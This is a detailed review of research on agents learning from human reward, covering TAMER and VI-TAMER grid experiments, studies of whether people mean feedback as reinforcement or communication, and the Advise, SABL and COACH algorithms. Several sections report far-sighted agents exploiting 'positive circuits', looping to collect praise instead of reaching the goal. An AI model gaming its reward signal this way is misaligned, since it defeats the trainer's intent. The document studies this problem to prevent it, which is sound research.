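Knox and Stone first reused the feedback from the earlier mountain car study. They built a fixed model of each of the 19 trainers' feedback, then used the model's predictions as the reward for a new agent at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent used a version of Sarsa that also searched up to three steps ahead. It practised for 4,000 episodes, each ending when the car reached the top or after 400 steps. Knox and Stone measured its final performance over the last 500 episodes.

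The agents got the worst possible score with all 19 trainer models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the γ = 1 agents for five of the models, and all five drove around roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out. The γ = 1 agents had usually performed well at first, for varying lengths of time, before their performance collapsed.

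These results are good evidence that a planner can exploit feedback that works well for a TAMER agent, but they don't show how people would train a planner. The 19 trainers had trained agents that responded to immediate reward, and someone who saw an agent start to circle might use the keys differently.

### Training planners on a grid

In the next study, trainers reacted to the planner itself. Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to teach a simulated robot called Kermitbot to find water. The robot moved through a grid of 30 cells with walls between some of them, and the shortest route took 19 moves. Participants first steered the robot to the water three times, then practised training it. In the real session, they trained it until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps (about four minutes).

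Participants pressed one key to send +1 and another to send −1. They knew that rapid presses made a stronger signal, but not the numeric values, and they could use the keys however they liked. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each person's robot one of five discount factors. Each group started with ten people, and between seven and ten remained after the researchers removed incomplete records, user errors and people who gave almost no feedback.

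Knox and Stone plotted the success rates without printing the numbers, but the group sizes and p-values imply the counts below. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if γ had no effect.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water all five times | p-value against γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
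| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 | Not given |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

The groups are small, but the decline is steep and in the direction expected from the argument about circuits. The balance of feedback also fits the argument. In each group with failures, the robots that never reached the water had the trainers who gave the highest ratios of reward to punishment. The ratio above which no robot reached the water also fell as γ rose. It would be odd for the least successful robots to get the most favourable feedback if there were no positive circuits.

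Trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. This adjustment was not enough for most trainers with a far-sighted robot.

Because the grid has so few cells, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's final feedback model for every possible loop. They found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3 per cent. Half of the trainers who mostly punished their robots still created one. The seven trainers who did not create one all gave less than 0.63 points of reward for each point of punishment. A trainer who wants to avoid positive circuits therefore has to be quite harsh in the right places, since slightly too much praise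 in one pair of neighbouring cells is enough to create one.

### Restarting the task at the goal

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone repeated the study but changed the agent's planning to treat reaching the water as a move back to the start. The robot itself returned to the start in both versions, so only the planning differed. They recruited 25 people for each discount factor and kept between 20 and 23 per group.

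Success rates no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1. The γ = 0.99 group had the highest success rate, with 19 of its 23 robots reaching the water five times within 300 steps. At γ = 1, 12 of 23 did so (p = 0.0574 for the difference). No other pair of groups differed significantly. Trainers who gave a higher proportion of reward were no longer at a disadvantage, and in the groups with γ at 0.9 or below, their robots were more successful. Knox and Stone described the 0.99 group as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward.

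The two experiments compared here took place at different times, and the groups in the episodic one were less than half the size of those in the other. But the change is large, and it follows directly from the arithmetic of the restart. The result gives no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0, since robots with either value could learn the route.

### Whether the robots had learned the goal

A planner might be worth the extra trouble if it learned more than a route, but Knox and Stone point out that it does not necessarily do so. A trainer can teach a goal, for example by giving +1 at the water and 0 everywhere else. But a trainer who gives +1 for each step along a chosen route and −1 for anything else conveys only the route, whatever γ is. Some participants described training roughly this way.

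Knox and Stone therefore tested the robots that had succeeded in the continuing task, giving them no further feedback. They first started each robot from ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. Robots trained with a higher γ reached the water within 100 steps more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 did so from all ten cells. The robots may have had different amounts of experience in those cells, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to γ alone. Even a robot that had learned only the route could pass this test, because a planner that assigns a high value to the praised cells will return to them from elsewhere and follow them to the water.

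The other test is harder to pass by returning to the old route. Knox and Stone blocked the cell two below the water, so the robot had to leave its learned route to reach the water. They set the predicted feedback for moving into the blocked cell to 0.

| γ in training | Robots that reached the water despite the block |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |
| 0 or 0.7 | None |

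Nine of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found a detour that nobody had taught them, which almost none of the robots trained at other values could do. This is the clearest benefit of planning in the six experiments. The other 10 failed, although they had a correct map and had reached the water at least five times. Their trainers' feedback had apparently made the route valuable without making the water valuable enough to be worth a detour.

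The water stayed in the same place in both tests. A robot would probably have coped badly with a new location, because Ĥ ties predicted praise to particular cells and moves. Ĥ would have kept predicting praise around the old location until the trainer came back to correct it.

### When the agent can plan only nearby

VI-TAMER can update every state because the task has only 30. This is impossible in a task the size of Tetris, so practical methods concentrate on states the agent has recently visited or could soon reach. Knox and Stone built such a planner, called aVI-TAMER, to test whether the success of the continuing task would carry over to this kind of planning. It repeatedly simulates sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates only the states along them. They kept γ at 0.99 for both planners.

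In the continuing task, aVI-TAMER did much worse than VI-TAMER. Robots with aVI-TAMER took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for those with VI-TAMER (p < 0.0001). VI-TAMER made 4,800 updates per step and aVI-TAMER typically made about 600, but Knox and Stone doubted that this explained the difference. Each extra level of search multiplies the number of sequences by four, so even four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of the search by less than one move.

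Knox and Stone again suspected that the positive bias was the cause. All values start at 0. Suppose the feedback around the start averages +0.5 per step. With γ at 0.99, the values of the cells there climb towards 50, while a distant cell that the planner has not updated stays at 0. The agent keeps choosing the familiar cells, so they get more updates and their values rise further. VI-TAMER avoids this because its sweeps also update unvisited cells. A cell next to one with a value of 50 gets a value of at least 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, since the agent can always step back. A little criticism is then enough to make the agent move to unvisited cells.

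The trainer cannot easily break the cycle, because nobody can praise the robot for moves near the water if it never goes there, and it won't go there until it has reason to expect praise. A common solution in reinforcement learning is to start all values high, so that unexplored states look attractive until the agent has tried them. Knox and Stone explain that this works poorly with human trainers because the agent would explore nearly everything, often against the trainer's feedback, and would seem unable to learn. The feedback model also changes throughout training. Resetting the values high after every change would discard what the agent had worked out, while setting them high only at the beginning would not encourage exploration later. In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone suggest that milder optimism might work, such as starting the feedback model at an estimate of the trainer's average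 reward, but they did not test this.

With aVI-TAMER, restarting the task at the goal no longer clearly improved performance, and success rates were similar in the episodic and continuing versions. Robots in the continuing version may have been better at retaining what they had learned. Among those that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 in the continuing version later fell back to a worse route, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.0923).

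A rerun of the mountain car analysis gave similar results, with some gain from restarting. The search-based Sarsa agent also updates mainly the states it visits. When Knox and Stone made its task continuing, it reached the top sooner at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per episode at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99. It did best at γ = 0.7, but only by 8 steps over γ = 0, which could easily be due to chance. It still did poorly at discount factors above 0.9.

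### Adding a way to fail

On the original grid, a trainer could succeed in the episodic version by punishing every step. If each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, the 19-step route has a return of about −17.4 and wandering forever has a return of −100, so the agent heads for the water. Few people would think of teaching this way, and it works only when the water is the only place the episode can end. It doesn't work in the continuing version, because every route has a return of −100.

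Knox and Stone therefore added a black pit that was closer to the start than the water. Falling into it ended the episode or, in the continuing version, sent the robot back to the start. Constant punishment would now teach an episodic agent to jump into the pit. If the pit were five steps away, the punishment for jumping in would add up to about 4.9. The design resembles many real tasks in which failure is quicker than success, such as driving somewhere without crashing.

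Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to one of the four combinations of planner and task version, again with γ at 0.99, and each group had 14 to 16 trainers after exclusions. On all three measures of success, VI-TAMER in the continuing task did better than both VI-TAMER in the episodic task and aVI-TAMER in the continuing task. The two VI-TAMER groups differed only in the restart, and all three differences between them were significant, with p < 0.0001 for the number of robots that reached the water ten times. This is stronger evidence for restarting than the comparison between separate experiments, because a single experiment randomly assigned people to the two versions.

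In the episodic task, a significantly higher proportion of robots reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER than with VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone think aVI-TAMER, the poorer planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. A better planner is therefore not always safer, since it is also better at exploiting mistakes in the learning objective. Knox and Stone had also predicted that the pit would make restarting more important for aVI-TAMER, but the results did not support this.

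### What a 30-cell grid can show

The small grid helps isolate problems with the objective because Knox and Stone could give the agent a perfect map, keep its behaviour close to optimal and search every loop in its feedback model. Poor planning therefore does not plausibly explain why VI-TAMER failed in the episodic task and succeeded in the continuing one. The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary human feedback often contains positive circuits and that restarting removes their effect on a good planner.

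The experiments provide much less evidence about whether far-sighted agents can learn long tasks from people. The grid has 120 combinations of cell and action, and a robot that completes the shortest route five times takes 95 steps, so a trainer can judge most of the important decisions within a few minutes. A robot in a building would have many more states and would usually have to learn its map while learning the task. It would also have to plan locally, and the bias caused trouble again under that condition. For practical use at the time, Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning and treated far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, likewise judged that TAMER was better than the best far-sighted methods at many complex tasks.

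The trainers in these studies had also driven the route themselves and could see the entire grid, so they could judge every step as it happened. This weakens the comparison between short-sighted and far-sighted agents, because planning by the agent should help most when the trainer cannot judge each step. None of the six experiments included such a task. The blocked route comes closest, but there the trainer was absent rather than unable to see ahead.

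A higher discount factor would not help with history-dependent tasks such as the patrol either. Ĥ uses only the current cell and action, so the planner would add up predictions that are already wrong.

Knox and Stone warn that different keys, instructions, algorithms or tasks might have changed their results. Their participants heard the words "reward and punishment" and learned that pressing faster sent more feedback, which may have encouraged them to think of it as an amount. Even so, most of them created loops that an agent adding up those amounts would gain by repeating forever. Success rates alone cannot show whether these trainers meant each press as part of a total or as a comment on what the robot had just done.

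## Experiments on what people mean by reward and punishment

A trainer who praises every step towards a goal may mean the praise as a reward that the learner should maximize, or as information about which actions the trainer thinks are right. If it is information, the learner should work out which actions those are and take them, even if something else would earn more praise.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, ran three sets of experiments to find out whether the reinforcement hypothesis or the communication hypothesis fits people's feedback. In one of their examples, parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. If the parents mean the candy as reinforcement, they expect him to learn that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. If they mean it as communication, they expect him to work out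 that using the toilet was the right thing to do. The researchers had presented early versions of some of the data in 2015.

### Two kinds of learner

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a trainer who gives feedback as reward for the agent to maximize has to keep track of the whole sequence of future rewards. If an agent blunders and then makes several good moves to limit the damage, the punishment for the blunder has to outweigh all the praise for the recovery. Otherwise the agent gains reward overall by blundering. A trainer who gives feedback as information only has to decide whether the latest action was right.

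Ho and colleagues wrote a formal model of the learner that suits each kind of feedback. The reward-maximising learner adds up discounted feedback and picks the action with the highest total, as VI-TAMER does. The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about π*, the policy that the trainer wants to teach, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

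Here P(π*) is the probability of a candidate policy before any feedback. Each later factor is the probability that a trainer teaching that policy would respond to action a in state s with feedback f. The ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. In the version that people trained, f ranges from −1 to +1, and each factor is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the policy recommends the action and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it does not.

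Suppose a robot in a corner can move only up or right, and at first considers both equally likely to be correct. It moves up and receives praise worth 0.5. The factor is about 0.73 for policies that move up and 0.27 for the others, so the probability that up is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Praise for the same move on a later visit raises the probability to 0.88. More praise makes the robot more certain, but the robot keeps no running total that it could increase by going back and repeating the move.

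A reward-maximising learner and an action-signalling learner end up doing the same thing if the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, so Ho and colleagues needed a task with several steps. They looked for positive circuits, which they call positive reward cycles. A circuit can trap a reward-maximising learner but does not harm an action-signalling one. People who intend their feedback as reward to be maximised should therefore avoid creating circuits, or remove them when they see a learner repeating one.

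### Feedback on single moves

The task takes place on a grid of nine tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and must reach a house at the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden it must avoid. The correct route takes four moves.

In the first experiment, 40 people recruited through Mechanical Turk watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. They responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues excluded one person because of a technical error.

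Ho and colleagues also asked which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to nothing, so that they didn't have to assume that praise exactly cancels out a scolding. Of the 39 participants, 25 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises, and 16 thought that it would prefer a shock followed by a biscuit. By the participants' own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit. They then calculated that a reward-maximising learner with γ = 0.99, given the slider values, would loop for 38 of the 39.

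One circuit follows the path to the tile next to the house, then returns to the start through the garden. People's feedback for the six moves in this circuit added up to +1.20 on average.

A general bias towards praise cannot explain these circuits. Knox and Stone's trainers gave more reward than punishment, but the average slider setting here was −0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. Feedback can average close to zero over the whole grid while a loop still yields net positive reward, because the learner can choose a loop that contains mostly rewarded moves.

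The type of reward made little difference either. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who used a scale of physical treatment (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) created a circuit, as did 35 of the 40 who used only scolding and praise.

The communication hypothesis fitted some people better than others. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even a backward one, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these 16 may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden. Feedback from these participants would mislead a learner that treats every rewarded move as correct, because they rewarded steps in both directions along the path.

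### Feedback on a dog that improves

Trainers might praise early progress generously and stop once the learner no longer needs it, which would remove the circuits. Ho and colleagues tested this with a single dog they had programmed to improve over several game days, whatever the trainer did. The dog performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, then walked the six-move circuit on day 8. The 37 participants whose data they analysed still gave this circuit feedback totalling +0.67 on average.

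In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the circuit. The average total was then +0.19, not significantly different from zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps before the last one.

The decline fits the idea that feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) built into a learning method in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. It could also be a slow withdrawal of reward, but someone who wanted to remove the circuit could have done it much faster by cutting the praise sharply or punishing the dog more for entering the garden.

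### Trainers whose learners loop

In the last set of experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Four of the six learners were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. Two of the reward-maximising learners learned by trial and error, and the other two planned with a correct map of the grid. The experiment had three versions, each with 180 people, who each trained one learner for ten game days of up to ten moves each. Ho and colleagues told them that their bonus depended on how well the learner performed alone afterwards. The learner was a dog in the first two versions, and it moved at random 20 per cent of the time in the first but never in the second. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

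Ho and colleagues first used simulated trainers to check whether all six learners could learn the task in the time available. All six could if the trainer rewarded only arrival at the house and punished entering the garden or walking backwards.

People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but in all three versions they were significantly more successful at teaching the complete task to action-signalling learners. The reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house. People were also less successful at teaching the planners than the trial-and-error learners, which were worse at maximising reward. Knox and Stone had found the same in their experiment with a pit, where the poorer planner did better in the episodic task.

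Trainers did not reduce their rewards when the learner exploited them. In the first version, rewards for the correct steps before the last one did not differ between action-signalling and reward-maximising learners (p = 0.86). Planners, which are best at exploiting circuits, got slightly more reward for these steps than trial-and-error learners did.

This does not necessarily conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that most trainers of the most far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward. A looping agent makes more wrong moves, so it can receive more punishment from a trainer whose standards have not changed. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing feedback for the same correct moves.

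The experiments are strong evidence that people do not tailor their rewards to a learner that adds them up, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create circuits by mistake. Someone who meant the feedback as reward to be added up might not work out why the dog kept turning back, especially in a session of at most 100 moves. People may also mean feedback both as reward of this kind and as a signal that an action was correct. Ho and colleagues point out that reward can signal "correct" partly because it is pleasant, and few people would use an electric shock to signal that an action was correct.

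Under either explanation, designing a learner to add up the feedback is a bad idea. The results do not count against TAMER, because its γ is 0. But TAMER predicts an amount of approval, whereas a learner based on the communication hypothesis estimates the probability that an action is right.

### Advise: labels from an unreliable trainer

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) had already introduced such a learner, called Advise. It treats each signal as a "right" or "wrong" label that may be mistaken, and needs one parameter, C, the probability that a label is correct.

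Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, and was equally likely to be optimal or not beforehand. The probability of these labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ if the action is optimal and (1 − C)ʳCʷ if it is not. Dividing the former by the sum of the two and cancelling common factors leaves only the difference Δ = r − w:

P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8 and Δ is 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Two "right" labels give this result, and so do seven "right" labels and five "wrong" ones.

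| Δ | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The formula assumes that each label is an independent judgement. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again, so five matching labels from the same person may be much weaker evidence than the last row suggests.

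Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only one optimal action in mind for each state. Labels for one action then affect the others, and the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to:

C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

For example, suppose C is 0.8 and the values of Δ are 2 for moving right, 1 for moving up and −1 for moving left. The products are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01, which give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01 after rescaling.

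Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from a programmed reward. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability based on its own experience by the probability based on the trainer's labels, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. If the probabilities of sidestepping and going straight on are 0.3 and 0.7 based on experience, and 0.94 and 0.06 based on the labels, the combined probability of sidestepping is about 0.87.

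A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that counting labels in effect converts them to values. Δ is a number that rises with praise, but Advise uses it only to compare actions in the same state and never adds it to the value of reaching that state.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping, which adds points to the programmed reward for each "right" label and subtracts them for each "wrong" one. They tested both on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose accuracy they could control. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward over 300 games.

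| Feedback | Game | Advise | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| After every action, always correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Reward shaping sometimes led to endless loops when feedback was infrequent or wrong. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to limit each label to one point to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost approached. Griffith and colleagues also tested a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, again giving feedback after half of the actions, with 80 per cent of it correct. Advise still helped, but reward shaping made almost no difference at its earlier settings.

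Cederborg and colleagues then tested Advise with 26 people, who labelled Pac-Man's moves in five-minute videos. With C set to 0.7, agents trained on their labels averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another. Agents with a simulated trainer averaged 444 and 372, and those with no trainer averaged 426 and 354. The human feedback worked better because people approved of several ways to win, while the simulated trainer marked any departure from its own winning policy as wrong. The people watched recordings rather than the agent that learned from their labels, and Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time to judge it.

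### SABL: evidence from silence

Cederborg and colleagues' participants gave no label for about 30 per cent of the moves. Advise ignores such moves, and the action-signalling learner in Ho and colleagues' experiments treats neutral feedback as equally likely after right and wrong actions. But Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, note that a trainer may stay silent deliberately, withholding reward to signal failure or withholding punishment to signal correct behaviour.

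Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) takes such habits into account. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) give the learner a model of how a trainer decides whether to respond, including how often the trainer stays silent after a right action and after a wrong one. If these two rates differ, the trainer's silence is evidence about whether the action was right.

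Suppose a robot has four possible moves in a cell, exactly one of which is right, and it considers all four equally likely. It tries one and the trainer does nothing. If the trainer stays silent after 90 per cent of right moves and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the probability that the move was right becomes:

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

The same silence has a different meaning for trainers with other habits.

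| Trainer's habit | Silent after a right move | Silent after a wrong move | Probability that the move was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly punishes | 90% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Responds to both equally | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Mostly rewards | 10% | 90% | 0.04 |

An agent that counts silence as 0 loses some of this information. If all its predictions start at 0 and the trainer only punishes, the agent rates a correct move that gets no response the same as moves it has never tried, whereas SABL would rank the correct move higher.

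Inferring from silence that a move was right depends on the trainer paying attention. If the trainer who mostly punishes is looking away 60 per cent of the time, the chance of silence rises to 96 per cent after a right move and 64 per cent after a wrong one. The probability that a move followed by silence was right is then only 0.33.

*Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reports user studies in which people differed in whether they were more likely to give explicit reward or explicit punishment. A second version of SABL therefore infers the trainer's strategy as well as the behaviour being taught. If explicit feedback has already made the agent confident about some moves, the agent can check how often the trainer responds to them and use that rate to interpret silence after other moves.

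When people gave the feedback, both versions learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. However, the task was a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation and chooses one action, which has no later consequences. Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers for sequential tasks and got similar results.

Silence is harder to interpret in practice than in these examples. Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned better if they counted silence as "good", even when the experimenters had told trainers that Pac-Man would take it to mean "bad". People may naturally use silence as approval, or counting it as approval may have helped because most of the moves deserved it. The second explanation fits the findings that the moves in the videos were better than random ones and that labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad".

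### What labels can teach about a long task

Advise and SABL avoid loops that arise only because the agent accumulates praise. A trainer can still create a loop by marking a backward move as correct, as did the trainers who rewarded every step onto the path. A programmed reward can also create one. As in TAMER, the trainer must judge actions by their later consequences. Advise can account for some of these consequences through its programmed reward, but someone has to write that reward.

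Feedback on one action can also tell a learner about other actions. One of Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learners considered all 2,592 policies for the nine-tile grid, so feedback about one tile revealed nothing about the others. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be optimal if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1, so it could use feedback on one move to infer which places the trainer valued and how to behave elsewhere. This is closer to learning a goal, but people trained this learner more slowly because it began by treating the path as valuable in itself and had to learn that only the house was.

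None of these learners can represent a patrol if their state is only the robot's current cell. If the robot moves right from the middle cell equally often on both legs, an error-free trainer's labels cancel out and Δ is 0. Advise then gives the move a probability of 0.5 for any value of C, the same as before any feedback. SABL has the same difficulty with silence, because a trainer who only punishes will stay silent after the move on one leg and criticize it on the other.

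Griffith and colleagues propose estimating the trainer's accuracy, C, during training, but a better estimate could make matters worse. If the agent estimated C from how often labels for the same move agree, it would get about 0.5 for this trainer and stop using the feedback.

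## COACH: feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

A trainer might praise a detour from a beginner and criticise the same detour from an agent that has learned a better route. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because its sign or size depends on how the agent has been behaving. Advise and SABL instead assume that a trainer who considers a move right will respond to it in the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested in an experiment whether people give policy-dependent feedback, then developed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from it.

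### The same step after different behaviour

In the experiment, people on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. After every step, participants set a slider from −50 to 50, with labelled points for treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock, and "Do Nothing" at 0.

According to the instructions, earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and participants saw an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

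Each participant trained the dog for three episodes, but the dog followed a fixed script regardless of the feedback. In the first two episodes, its behaviour was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. In the third episode, its behaviour was alright for every group. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third episode, when the dog made the same move from the same cell in all three groups.

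| First two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

Wilcoxon signed-rank tests checked whether responses leaned to one side of zero. A Kruskal–Wallis test found a difference among the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the group that had seen bad behaviour differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple tests), but the other two did not differ significantly from each other.

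Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could also cause that decline. Fatigue cannot explain why people in one group praised a step that people in another criticised, so the result is good evidence against treating feedback as a fixed property of the state and action. It is weaker evidence that trainers can track an agent's policy unaided, because the instructions told participants how good their dog was. Responses also varied a lot. After bad behaviour, the mean was well below the median, so some participants must have punished the improved step quite heavily.

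### What the advantage function predicts

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), as a model of this kind of feedback. Suppose each of the dog's routes is a single choice, and the bad, alright and good routes have values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The alright route then has an advantage of +0.2 if the dog always takes the bad route (V = 0.5), and −0.2 if it always takes the good route (V = 0.9).

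The model therefore predicts the change from praise to criticism, but it doesn't fit the middle group as well. A dog that always takes the alright route has a V of 0.7, so taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet this group gave the most negative feedback on average. The instructions asked for the fastest route, so these participants may have compared the dog's behaviour with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past behaviour. Feedback that mixes the two comparisons would be policy-dependent, but it wouldn't be an advantage.

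The advantage also explains why praise should fade. Suppose that an agent chooses between a better action a, with probability p, and a worse action b. Then V = pQ(a) + (1 − p)Q(b), and the two advantages are:

A(a) = (1 − p) × [Q(a) − Q(b)]
A(b) = −p × [Q(a) − Q(b)]

If the values of the two actions differ by 0.4 and stay the same throughout training, the feedback changes as follows.

| Probability of the better action | Feedback for the better action | Feedback for the worse action |
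|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 |

The trainer praises the better action strongly when the agent rarely takes it, and stops praising it once the agent always does. Criticism of a mistake is harshest when the agent rarely makes it. When the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so a trainer who follows the model exactly never praises the agent.

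An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues connects these patterns to three strategies from behaviour analysis, the field that studies how to train animals and people with rewards. "Diminishing returns" means praising a good action less as the learner adopts it, which saves the trainer work and removes the need for a separate testing phase. "Differential feedback" means responding more strongly to larger improvements, so the learner concentrates on what matters most. "Policy shaping" means rewarding an imperfect action while it improves on the learner's current behaviour and punishing it later. This last name is confusing because Griffith and colleagues also used it for Advise, which assumes the right action in each state never changes.

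Advantage feedback also avoids the positive circuits that trapped the far-sighted agents. In each state, the advantages average to 0 when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so an agent that follows its usual policy round a loop receives zero total feedback on average. This only works if the trainer stops praising familiar actions, and many of Ho and colleagues' participants did so only partly.

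### Deriving the update

COACH adapts a family of algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, which has adjustable parameters θ. The critic learns to estimate state values from a programmed reward, and after each step it calculates how much better the result was than it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the critic's values are correct, δ equals the advantage on average. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive δ. COACH replaces δ with the trainer's signal f, so the agent needs neither a critic nor a programmed reward.

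The justification comes from the policy gradient theorem. Let ρ be the agent's expected discounted return from the start of the task. The theorem gives the direction in which a small change to θ increases ρ fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to each parameter. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits a state, with later visits counting for less:

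d(s) = P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …

The agent cannot add up every state and action while it is running, so it has to estimate the sum from the actions it takes. Multiplying and dividing by π(s, a) makes this possible:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × Q(s, a)

The inner sum is now an average over the agent's own choices, and each action it takes gives one sample of that average. Dividing by the probability compensates for the agent choosing some actions more often than others.

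Next, V(s) can be subtracted from Q(s, a) without changing the average. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0:

Σₐ ∇π(s, a) V(s) = V(s) × ∇1 = 0

This turns Q into the advantage. Putting the trainer's feedback in its place gives the COACH update, with step size α:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Suppose a robot can move right or up and has a preference score for each move, both starting at 0. The probability of moving right is e^(score for right) / (e^(score for right) + e^(score for up)), so it starts at 0.5. For this policy, the update raises the chosen action's score by αf times the probability of not choosing it, and lowers the other score by the same amount.

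With α at 1, praise of +1 for moving right changes the score for right to 0.5 and the score for the other action to −0.5, which raises the probability of moving right to 0.73. A second +1 adds only 0.27 to the score for right and raises the probability to about 0.82. Criticism of −1 would have moved the scores in the opposite direction. Silence leaves both scores unchanged, whereas the version of TAMER that counts silence as 0 would lower a positive prediction.

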